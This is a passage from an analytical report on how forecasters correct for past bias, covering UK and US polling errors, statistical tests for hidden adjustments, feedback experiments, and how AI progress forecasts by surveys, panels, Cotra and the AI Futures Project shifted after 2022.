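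However, Sturgis and Jennings had found that 18- to 24-year-olds said they were no more likely to vote than in 2015. The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, later found no clear evidence of a surge in youth turnout either. Estimates of youth turnout also vary a lot between elections. Wells quotes House of Commons Library figures that put the turnout gap between young and old at 36 points in 2005, 23 in 2010 and 35 in 2015. A pollster who assumed the gap would stay the same as at the previous election would have been wrong by 13 points in 2010 and 12 in 2015.

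Under both explanations, a correction based on 2015 was too large in 2017, but the implications for later elections differ. If young people had turned out in unusually high numbers, the correction could become right again once their turnout fell back. If the pollsters had repaired their samples, it would stay too large for as long as the repairs lasted.

These results don't make raw figures better than weighted ones, since the raw figures in 2015 were wrong by almost 7 points. Curtice notes that polls typically reach too few young and working-class people, and that at least one of the final 2017 polls had deliberately interviewed extra people in some parts of the country. The errors in an unweighted sample sometimes cancel out, as they may have in 2017, but a user cannot count on it. Comparing raw and published figures is useful because it shows when the error arose, which was before weighting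 in 2015 and mostly during weighting in 2017.

### Adding a correction for 2015 from outside

On the eve of the 2017 election, a poll user who remembered 2015 might have added that year's polling error of 6.6 points to the Conservatives' average lead of 7.9 and expected them to win by 14.5. That would have been 12 points too high, more than twice the pollsters' error. The adjustment would not have seemed strange during the campaign, when, as Sturgis and Jennings mention, a popular theory held that the polls were again overstating Labour.

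This user could have learned from the council's list of changes that almost every firm had already reacted to 2015. According to Sturgis and Jennings's figures, turnout weighting now added about 4.4 points instead of less than 1, so the published leads contained at least 3.4 points of new correction. Subtracting this from 6.6 leaves an uplift of about 3. Even that would have produced a lead of 11, which is worse than the published average, because the better samples had removed more of the old error, by an amount the tables do not show.

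A more careful user might have applied the 6.6-point uplift to the raw figures, since these had the same error as the published figures in 2015. That would have raised the raw 2017 lead from 1 point to 7.6, almost exactly what the pollsters published. Their adjustments had added about as much as the whole 2015 error, as if the samples had not improved at all. This may be partly a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from firms that checked their new methods against the 2015 result.

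If the 2015 methods would have missed by 6.6 points again, the absorbed share in 2017 was about 1.8. Nobody can check that assumption, because most firms had stopped using those methods. In June 2017 the best course was to add no uplift and treat leads of about 3.5 points (without turnout weights) and 8 points (with them) as equally believable. The actual lead was just below that range, and far from 14.5.

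### Shifting polls by their last error

Political Wire's *U.K. Turnout Models Ignored Surge In Youth Vote* (2017) quotes Nate Silver, founder of the American poll-averaging site FiveThirtyEight, calling the 2017 result "a case of an overcorrection". Poll aggregators like Silver generally argue against shifting polls by the amount of their last error. Pollsters have usually reacted to that error themselves, so its direction is a poor guide to the direction of the next.

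The British Polling Council's *The 2024 General Election* gives the polls' average errors for 2019 and 2024. In 2019 the polls had the Conservatives 1.4 points too low and Labour 0.5 too high. In 2024 they had the Conservatives 2.8 points too low and Labour 4.0 too high, which put the gap between the parties off by 6.8 points, about as much as in 2015.

| Election | Error in the published Conservative lead | Error if a user had added the previous election's error |
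|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −5.4 | −12.0 |
| 2019 | +1.9 | +7.3 |
| 2024 | +6.8 | +4.9 |

The published leads were wrong by an average of 4.7 points, regardless of direction, and the shifted leads would have been wrong by 8.1. The shift would have helped only in 2024. Three elections are not many, but people do make this mistake. Stephen Fisher, an Oxford political scientist who gave evidence alongside Sturgis, recalled that commentators in 2019 worried about a repeat of the 2017 error and hardly discussed a repeat of 2015. Many were surprised by the size of the Conservative majority.

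The council describes a lasting tendency for polls to overstate Labour, and 2017 was only the second election since 1987 in which they had Labour too low. But adding a flat 3 points to the Conservative lead at each of these three elections would still have left an average error of 4.4 points, hardly better than with no correction. The tendency helps to predict the direction of the error, but the size of the error has varied too much for a fixed uplift to help much.

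Fisher thought the most successful firms in 2019 were those that had noticed that people who voted Labour in 2017 were becoming less likely to say so. Pollsters who weight by past vote would conclude that their samples had too few Labour voters, and would wrongly give more weight to those who still reported voting Labour. YouGov and Opinium could see this because they had asked the same people over several years.

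American polls understated support for Donald Trump in 2016, mainly in individual states, and again in 2020, when national polling was what the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *The Politics of Polling* (2020) called "seriously inaccurate". In 2024, many pollsters weighted their samples so that the votes people recalled casting in 2020 matched the actual result. This makes up for missing Trump voters, but it can also overcorrect, because some people wrongly remember voting for the winner, who in 2020 was Joe Biden. A sample can then seem to have too many Biden voters when it does not, and weighting them down raises Trump's share.

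The national averages still understated Trump's margin in 2024, by between 2 and 3 points compared with about 4 in 2020. A user who had added the full 4 points would have overshot by 1 or 2 points, but would still have come slightly closer than someone who added nothing. The error was about a third smaller than in 2020, though recalled-vote weighting may not be the reason. To measure its effect, an analyst would need each poll with and without that weight, as Sturgis and Jennings had for turnout in 2017.

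## Testing for an adjustment that nobody recorded

Many forecasts come with no weighting tables, risk assessment or list of changes in method. An outsider can still look for signs of an adjustment in the forecasters' errors and revisions, or get the forecasters to help. There are five ways of doing this, and all of them can give a positive result even when nobody has corrected for past bias.

### Average errors before and after the publicity

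The most direct test splits the forecasts at the date when the bias became widely known and compares the average error before and after. The split uses the date each forecast was made, because some questions that resolve after the publicity have forecasts from before it. If the panel's forecasts were too low by an average of 0.8 in log-odds before the date and 0.3 after it, the fall of 0.5 suggests an embedded adjustment and an absorbed share of about 0.6. If the later forecasts were too high on average, that would suggest the panel had added too much.

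Individual errors vary a lot, so the test takes more questions than many users have. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 on both sides, then to detect a fall of size d the user needs n questions on each side, where

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it happened. For a fall of 0.5, n is 30.7, so the user needs 31 questions from before the publicity and 31 from after it. A fall of 0.25 would take 123 on each side. Having more questions from before the publicity reduces the number needed from after it, but only up to a point. With 200 from before, the user would still need 17 from after to detect a fall of 0.5.

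Measuring the fall in bias takes far more data than detecting it. With 31 questions on each side, the 95% confidence interval around an estimated fall of 0.5 runs from about 0.15 to 0.85. If the old bias was 0.8, the absorbed share could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. The user would know that the bias had fallen, but not whether to add most of the old uplift or none of it.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose five questions ask about next year's scores on five AI benchmarks, and one new training method raises all five scores. The five forecasts are too low for the same reason, so together they provide little more evidence than one. If questions come in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the user needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many questions. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is three times as many, or about 93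 questions on each side.

Overlapping forecasts of a single series cause the same problem. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025) used only current-quarter forecasts because one shock can affect several longer-range forecasts at once.

The average error can fall even if forecasters adjust nothing. Progress may have slowed, or the later questions may have been easier. People also tend to write about a bias when it is unusually large, so part of the bias may have been bad luck that was unlikely to continue. Tests in the early 1980s suggested that economic expectations were biased, and some economists came to treat this as established. Croushore, in *Forecast bias in two dimensions*, describes how the results later reversed as the tests covered more years.

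The measured bias in a forecast can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. In a 2025 paper, Croushore examined forecasts of US corporate profits as a share of GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasts were too low by an average of 0.05 percentage points when compared with the earliest official figures, but by 1.21 points when compared with the latest revised figures.

Croushore then simulated a user who measured the bias over the previous five years and added it to each new forecast. When the user measured the bias against revised data but was predicting the earliest figures, the root mean squared error grew by 39%. Adding only half the bias reduced that increase to 11%. When the user measured the bias against the earliest figures too, the full correction increased the error by only 5%, so most of the increase came from mixing two definitions of the actual figure.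 Even the consistent correction didn't help, because the bias kept changing. Croushore describes a cycle in which forecasts get worse, and forecasters then respond to their errors by improving their models.

### The gap from a mechanical baseline

Another test compares the forecasts with a fixed rule that publicity can't affect. The user chooses the rule before looking at the results, applies it to every year and tracks the gap between the forecast and the rule. In this invented series for the exam panel, the rule is last year's pass rate plus one point, and between years 3 and 4 newspapers report the panel's bias.

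| Year | Baseline | Panel's forecast | Gap | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 60 | −8 | 70 |
| 2 | 71 | 61 | −10 | 71 |
| 3 | 72 | 63 | −9 | 73 |
| 4 | 74 | 69 | −5 | 74 |
| 5 | 75 | 71 | −4 | not yet known |

The panel used to forecast 9 points below the baseline on average, and now forecasts 4.5 points below it. Its old bias was 10 points, so the 4.5-point change suggests an absorbed share of 0.45. This test is quicker than comparing errors because the user can include year 5 without waiting for the exam results. It is also less noisy, because an unexpected result in a given year doesn't affect the gap between that year's forecast and the baseline.

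An unexpected result affects the next year's baseline. If the pass rate in year 3 had been 68% instead of 73%, the baseline for year 4 would have been 69%, and there would have been no gap even with the same forecast. A rule that averages several years is less affected by one unexpected result. The panel may also know something that isn't in the rule, such as that the ministry has shortened the syllabus.

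Forecasters may also have begun to trust the baseline more. In that case, forecasts that used to be above it should fall and those that used to be below it should rise, whereas a correction for a one-sided bias should move them all in the same direction. The user needs many forecasts to tell the two explanations apart. Companies often have enough because their planners start from a computer's sales forecast and then adjust it.

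Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts’ SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, compared a statistical program's forecasts with managers' forecasts at a large pharmaceutical company. The 21 managers, each in a different country, forecast monthly sales of each product. In August and September 2007, they learned at headquarters that they adjusted the program's forecasts too often, and more often upward than downward. They also learned how accurate their own forecasts had been and how the program worked. Afterwards, the share of the program's forecasts that they raised fell from 57.1% to 53.6%, the share they lowered rose by 2.2 percentage points, and the share they left unchanged rose from under 0.3% to 1.6%.

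This looks like a correction for bias, but the adjustments also became smaller relative to the program's forecasts, which could mean the managers had come to trust the program more. Probably both happened, since the session covered both subjects. There was no comparison group of managers who had missed the session, and the later data cover only October to December. The managers' forecasts had been less accurate than the program's by an average of 1.8% of sales. This gap fell to 0.2% after the session, but the change was not statistically significant.

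An average gap can also hide two different biases. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes planners in supply-chain companies who adjust a simple statistical forecast to allow for market intelligence about exceptional circumstances. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. A user who applied one average correction to all these forecasts would correct the raised ones too little and the lowered ones too much. It is better to estimate the bias separately for each group, then check whether each bias has changed.

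### Revisions that keep going the same way

If forecasters update the same forecast several times before the result, their revisions are also evidence. A forecaster who has used all the available information should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Suppose a panel member now forecasts 66%, and thinks next month's forecast is equally likely to be 66% or 70%. The member should already be forecasting the average, 68%. If F(t) is the outcome the forecaster expects given everything known at time t, the expected value of F(t+1) − F(t) is zero.

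The user can list each forecaster's revisions and check whether one upward revision tends to follow another. If forecasts used to start low and rise gradually, but are now revised both up and down, the forecasters are probably starting from a higher figure, which suggests they already adjust for their bias. If the forecasts now fall gradually, the adjustment is probably too large. Continued upward revisions are harder to interpret, because the forecasters may still be reacting too slowly to news, or they may be correcting for their past low forecasts a little at a time, for example by adding 2 points a month.

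Slow reactions are common among professional forecasters. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between successive revisions. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, repeated the test on US surveys using only data available at the time. Compared with expecting no revision, using past revisions to predict later ones reduced the squared error by 20% or more for short-term interest rates and housing starts, but gave worse predictions for real GDP and unemployment.

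A short run of revisions in one direction proves little. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, five in a row will go the same way one time in 16. Among ten independent forecasters, there is a 48% chance that at least one will have such a run. A run may also occur because good news arrives several months in a row.

Some forecasts should move the same way most of the time. If an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given month, the probability that it happens within a year is 21.5%. If the first month passes without it, the probability for the remaining 11 months is 19.9%. A good forecaster will revise slightly downward in 98% of months and jump to 100% in the other 2%. The average revision is zero, but a user who only counted directions would find a strong downward pattern. For probabilities, it is better to average the revisions than to count their directions.

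Averaging across people can create a pattern as well. If ten experts each read an important report in a different week and immediately revise their forecasts in full, their average forecast rises gradually over ten weeks even though none of them was slow to revise. Eva and Winkler mention this possibility. Testing forecasters individually avoids the problem.

*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) recommends pooling revisions across several events when there are few forecasts for each. Pooling makes the test more powerful, but if one piece of news moved all the forecasts, the user has less evidence than the number of revisions suggests.

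Another approach is to measure how far a probability moves in total. Augenblick and Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that if a forecaster updates correctly, the movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. For a probability that starts at p and ends at 0 or 1, the squared changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average, or 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. A forecast that climbs from 50% to 100% in five equal steps has a total of only 0.05. If many forecasts have totals this low, the forecasters are probably reacting too slowly.

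These tests miss a forecaster who publishes 60% and never revises it. The user can catch some of these cases by treating the outcome as the final revision.

### Forecasters who knew about the misses and forecasters who did not

If knowing about past misses leads people to adjust, forecasters who know about them should give different forecasts from those who don't. A comparison of existing forecasters is hard to interpret, because people who have read about the misses probably follow the subject more closely and may have other reasons to forecast higher. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing at random which forecasters to tell about the misses.

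Suppose a researcher recruits 93 people who know little about the exam and divides them at random into three groups of 31. The first group sees only general background about this year's exam. The second also sees the pass rates from earlier years. The third sees those pass rates next to the panel's old forecasts, which were 10 points too low. Everyone then makes the same set of forecasts. Comparing the second group's forecasts with the first's shows how much people learn from past results. Comparing the third group's with the second's shows how much more people add to their forecasts once they know about the bias.

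If people's average forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds, groups of 31 people are just large enough to detect a difference of 0.5. The formula is the same as the one for questions. The experiment compares forecasts with each other, so there is no need to wait for the exam results.

The result could still be misleading. People who see a list of low forecasts may guess that the researcher wants higher ones and raise theirs, which would exaggerate the effect. If some of the people who don't see the list have already read about the bias in the news, the difference between the groups will be too small. The experiment also measures how new recruits react, while the panel's members may have known about their misses for years and can't forget them.

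In most related experiments, researchers have given people feedback on their own errors. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, followed about 1,000 business owners in Utah for 13 months. Owners in the control group overestimated the next month's revenue growth by a median of 5 percentage points. Every month, immediately before asking for the next forecast, the researchers showed each owner in a second, randomly chosen group their previous forecast, the actual growth and the error. This did not reduce the overestimation.

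Yang and colleagues think the owners found another way to stay optimistic. Some blamed a shortfall on outside causes even when the typical firm in their industry had beaten its forecast. A forecaster who explains a miss as bad luck has no reason to adjust for it. Among owners who saw their errors, those who blamed outside causes in this way overestimated more, but there was no clear link in the control group.

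*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) reports four randomised trials with firms. Encouraging better use of data and offering incentives made forecasts slightly more accurate, but the improvements did not last into later rounds. Training and prompts to think through different scenarios had no measurable effect.

*Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) reports two other experiments that found more of an effect. People who learned the actual inflation rate after forecasting it made smaller overestimates, and this lasted after the feedback stopped. More feedback did not increase the effect. According to Niu and Harvey's description of their data, the feedback also made forecasts more erratic, which in one experiment cancelled out the benefit of the smaller bias. A group can therefore remove much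 of its bias without becoming more accurate, so a user who tracks only the size of the errors may miss the adjustment.

Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes (2016), in *Using a rolling training approach to improve judgmental extrapolations*, examined which kind of feedback works best. They had 105 engineering students in Athens extend graphs of real quarterly data. After each practice round, about half saw whether each forecast had been too high or too low, and by how much. The others saw only the size of the errors. Compared with forecasts made without feedback, accuracy improved by 4.9% for the students who saw the direction of their errors and by 3.9% for the others, but only the first improvement was statistically significant. The feedback rounds also gave the students extra practice on the same graphs, which may explain some of the improvement.

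Together, these experiments don't support a standard value for the absorbed share. They also mostly concern forecasts that people could check within months. Forecasters who wait years for an outcome get much less personal feedback and may react differently to a published study of their group's errors.

### Asking for two numbers

A user who can contact the forecasters can ask each of them for two numbers, one before any allowance for past bias and one after. Ideally, each forecaster writes down the first number before seeing the record of past errors. If a forecaster writes 60% and then 66%, and past forecasts were 10 points too low on average, the user can add 10 points to the first number or 4 to the second.

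Asking forecasters afterwards for their unadjusted estimate is much less reliable. Yang and colleagues asked owners in their control group how far off their previous month's forecast had been. The median answer was zero, although the median error was 5 percentage points. People who misremember an error after a month are unlikely to do better with an unadjusted estimate from a year ago that they may never have written down.

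Even a first number written down in advance may already include an adjustment, because practised forecasters can adjust without noticing. Forecasters who expect to give a second number may also keep the first one low to leave room for an increase, and being asked for a second number can suggest that a change is expected. The user can check for these effects by asking a random subset of the forecasters for only one number. If their answers average 66%, while the others average 60% and then 66%, the group's ordinary forecasts probably already include the adjustment.

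The two numbers may also differ for reasons unrelated to past bias. Goodwin (1996), in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, points out that many forecasts are really decisions, because errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. An official who has to provide college places might raise an expected pass rate of 60% to 66% because a shortage would be worse than a few empty seats. The user should therefore ask separately for the expected pass rate and the figure the official would use for planning.

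Written explanations can show why a number changed. "We were too low last year, so I went higher" describes a correction for past bias, while "the syllabus is shorter" describes news about the exam. Some explanations, such as "pass rates are rising faster than I thought", could belong in either category. It helps if two people classify the explanations independently, without seeing the forecasts. A missing explanation is weak evidence that no correction was made, because people don't write down everything that influenced them.

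### Learning about the world or correcting for one's record

A past miss is evidence about both the forecaster and the world. Suppose two panel members each raise their forecast from 60% to 66%. One has studied the recent results and concluded that students are improving faster than expected. The other still calculates 60% but adds 6 points because the panel's past forecasts were too low. Their published forecasts are identical, so comparing errors, gaps or revisions can't distinguish the two reasons. The three-group experiment can distinguish them for new recruits, and first numbers and written explanations sometimes can for the panel.

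Forecasters can miss several times in a row without doing anything wrong. Eva and Winkler cite earlier work showing that people who learn rationally about an infrequent change in the economy can make errors that look predictable in a small sample. If student performance suddenly starts improving faster, a sensible panel's forecasts will be too low for a few years, until it has enough evidence of the change. An uplift based on those years will be too large once the panel has caught up, even if its members have never considered their past errors.

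A user choosing an uplift today often doesn't need to know which explanation is right. If the pass rate is 70% again, both panel members' forecasts are 4 points too low, and the user should add 4 points to either one. If the panel has already allowed for students improving faster, a user who adds points for that reason makes the same mistake as one who adds the old uplift.

The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose students no longer improve faster than expected, so a calculation of 62% is now correct. The member who adds 6 points by habit will publish 68%, which is 6 points too high. The member who follows the results should lower their forecast as new results arrive, though perhaps a year late.

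The reason for a panel member's adjustment also matters when the user wants to apply the estimate to another kind of question. Someone who raised their exam forecasts after learning something about exam results may leave their university admissions forecasts as they were, while someone who decided "I'm always too low" might raise those as well.

Finally, the explanation determines whether the old errors are still useful. If the panel makes the same calculation as before and then adds points, the old errors still apply to that calculation, and a user who can obtain the unadjusted 60% can safely add the full 10 points to it. If the panel has changed how it reaches its estimate, there is no unadjusted figure to obtain, and the old errors describe a method the panel no longer uses.

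If the same kind of question has enough recent outcomes and conditions seem stable, the user can measure the remaining error without explaining it. That error may be large even when forecasters have clearly been learning. Eva and Winkler note that professional forecasters kept lowering their interest-rate forecasts over several decades but consistently underestimated how far rates would fall. Correcting their forecasts of ten-year US government bond yields by the average past error would have reduced the squared error by about 30%. The same correction to forecasts of one measure of inflation would have increased it by about 42%.

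How to measure the remaining error depends on how fast it is changing. A common approach, Theil's method, fits a straight line to past outcomes and forecasts, outcome = α + β × forecast, and uses the line to correct new forecasts. If β is 1, the correction is a fixed uplift of α. Because the method gives old and recent errors equal weight, it can keep correcting a bias that has disappeared. In *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997), Goodwin tested an alternative that gives recent errors more weight. For example, if each period gets 0.8 times the weight of the next, an error five periods older than the latest gets about a third of the latest error's weight.

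In Goodwin's experiment, 100 people made forecasts from series of data, some of which had a changing pattern. For some series, Theil's method made the forecasts much less accurate. The version that gave more weight to recent errors worked well under a wide range of conditions and never made the original forecasts significantly worse.

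## Whether AI forecasters changed their forecasts after 2022

In 2022 and 2023, people who forecast AI progress learned that they had underestimated it. Their later forecasts show faster progress. But strong new AI models came out in the same period, so forecasters had a reason to change their minds even if they had never read about their past errors.

### The misses that became public

The best-documented underestimates come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021. He asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, how well the best AI model would do on two hard tests by June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school maths contests, they expected about 13%, and the best model scored 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, they expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%.

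ChatGPT came out a few months later, followed by GPT-4. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models had surprised researchers, superforecasters and almost everyone else. Its evidence included press coverage that called ChatGPT "breathtaking" and AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's statement to a US Senate committee that the leap surprised him and many others. The post predicted more surprises and asked experts to register forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

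Forecasters who read this learned the direction of their bias and its size on two tests. Nobody could measure the bias in their forecasts of human-level AI, which had not arrived. To correct those forecasts, they would have had to assume that their error on maths problems carried over to forecasts of an event decades away. In the honour-society experiments described earlier, people hardly corrected for biases that nobody had named.

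### The surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asked them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, in a separate question, when the same will be true of every occupation. The analysts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average reaches 50%, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

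| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The one-year change is too small to mean anything. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in a preprint of the same paper that changes to their code and data cleaning moved the 2022 figure from 2059 to 2060.

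The date for every occupation is harder to interpret. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, a net shift of only 20 years. Part of the shift after 2022 may be a return from an unusually late estimate.

The 2022 survey closed before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 survey opened after GPT-4 and much of the publicity about past misses. This timing is good for a before-and-after comparison, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the new models from that of the publicity.

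Of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The expected wait for AI that can write a *New York Times* bestseller fell by more than half, which moved the date to about 2030, according to AI Impacts. This looks more like a response to what the new models could do than a general correction, because nearly all of the dates should have moved earlier if researchers had decided that their forecasts were always too late. The evidence is weak, since each task had only about 250 estimates in 2023 and some of the later dates may be noise.

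Comparisons with 2016 are less useful for single tasks, because respondents can only give dates after the survey they are answering. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. But if researchers in 2016 expected a task by 2020, respondents had to give a later date when AI Impacts asked again in 2022, whatever they thought about the pace of progress.

The surveys also asked researchers whether their own area had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time in it. The share who said the second half rose only slightly, from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, even though the forecast shifted by 13 years. Many researchers may have changed their forecasts in response to language models built by other people.

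### Who answered the surveys

The average forecast can move when different people respond, even if nobody changes their mind. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. At most 738 of the 2,778 people who answered in 2023 could also have answered in 2022, so at least 73% of the 2023 respondents had no 2022 forecast to revise.

Grace and colleagues checked whether the wider invitation explained the shift, and found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. Where respondents had studied made more difference. People who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to match humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. But increasing their share of the sample by 20 percentage points would have moved the average date by only about two years, and even a sample made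 up entirely of them would not have produced the 13-year shift.

Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The low rate matters for this comparison only if the kinds of people who responded changed between surveys, for example because ChatGPT made enthusiasts keener to answer. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which makes such a change less likely but does not rule it out. The invitation also linked to earlier surveys, so some respondents may have seen the previous dates before giving their own, which would probably have kept their answers closer to the old ones.

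The headline year also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merged the questions on tasks and occupations and used the median curve instead of the mean. This gave 2073 instead of 2047 for the same 2023 answers, a difference twice as large as the shift from 2022 to 2023. The shift is still meaningful because Grace and colleagues used one method for both years, but dates from different methods are not comparable.

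AI Impacts received 1,580 responses to its 2024 survey. The report's title begins *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. The results were still unpublished in October 2025. Respondents answered in 2024, so their forecasts do not take account of the models of 2025 and 2026.

### Asking the same people twice

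On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and update forecasts, the median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) also moved years earlier during 2022 and 2023. People join and leave these questions, and most can see the current median before they answer, so a change in the median does not show how many people changed their minds, or why.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel by surveying the same people more than once. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers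 of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The general public's average rose by only 0.07.

These averages combine moves in both directions. Of the 264 people, about 15% (roughly 40) moved up by more than one level and 11% (roughly 29) moved down by that much. A shared correction for past bias should have moved most people the same way. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, so small upward moves could still have been common.

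The superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did. They may have been correcting for past underestimation, since Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most. But they also started lower than the experts, and may simply have moved toward the experts' view. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

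By summer 2025, the misses of 2021 and 2022 had been public for two years or more, so panel members who wanted to correct for them had probably done so before giving their first answer. The rise since then is more likely to reflect newer models or newer misses than a correction for the old ones.

In 2026 the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive, and the experts' median was 2050. That is later than the 2047 from the 2023 survey, but it doesn't show that experts had become more cautious, because the panel's question used a different definition, went to different people and asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

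### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Averaged forecasts rarely come with reasons, but some individual forecasters publish their reasoning. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can handle by how long a human expert would need to do them. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year.

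The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The record had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so extending the trend by a year gave slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

Cotra's adjustment is unusually visible because she published both the trend figure and the final one, so users can see that she added roughly a fifth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that the recent trend might have been faster than the long-run one. She does not say that she added the extra hours because her earlier forecasts had been too low. Yet she had good reason to know about that problem, since Planned Obsolescence, where she published the forecast, had warned about it in 2023, and she acknowledges an earlier miss with the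 "(again)" in her title.

By 5 March Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). But METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

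Her January adjustment, from 20 hours to 24, was about a quarter of a doubling. Going from 20 hours to her March estimate of 100 takes 2.3 doublings, so the adjustment covered only about 11% of that distance. Even if she had privately meant all of it as a correction for past bias, it was small compared with her response to a single new model.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

For the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the obvious risk was instead expecting too much. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which they published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

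Their later updates track a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The table gives the median dates forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
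| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April update is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which implies that the previous revision had moved the forecasts later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) attribute the change mainly to new data. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and three new models had continued the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

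They also checked their own record by comparing *AI 2027* with what had happened since, and found that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, something the scenario put 24 months away would take about 37 months. This corrects for past error, but the error was a scenario that moved too fast. The adjusted scenario still supported the move to earlier dates, because it put the automated coder in 2028, before Kokotajlo's January median of late 2029. By August they estimated the speed at 70–90%, which shortens the 37 months to between 27 and 34.

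Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe the August change as small and put more weight on a new method. The method starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, which is unrelated to the bias uplifts discussed elsewhere in this report. Kokotajlo estimated the current factor at 2 and assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder would need a factor of about 20, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

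A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic had produced a factor of 4. The August update warns that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and Kokotajlo's factor of 2 also reflects lower estimates from other sources. Starting from 4 would have brought the date forward by about eight months, to the autumn of 2027. The forecast therefore already includes a correction for other people's optimism, and a user who moved the date later because AI companies exaggerate would be correcting for it twice.

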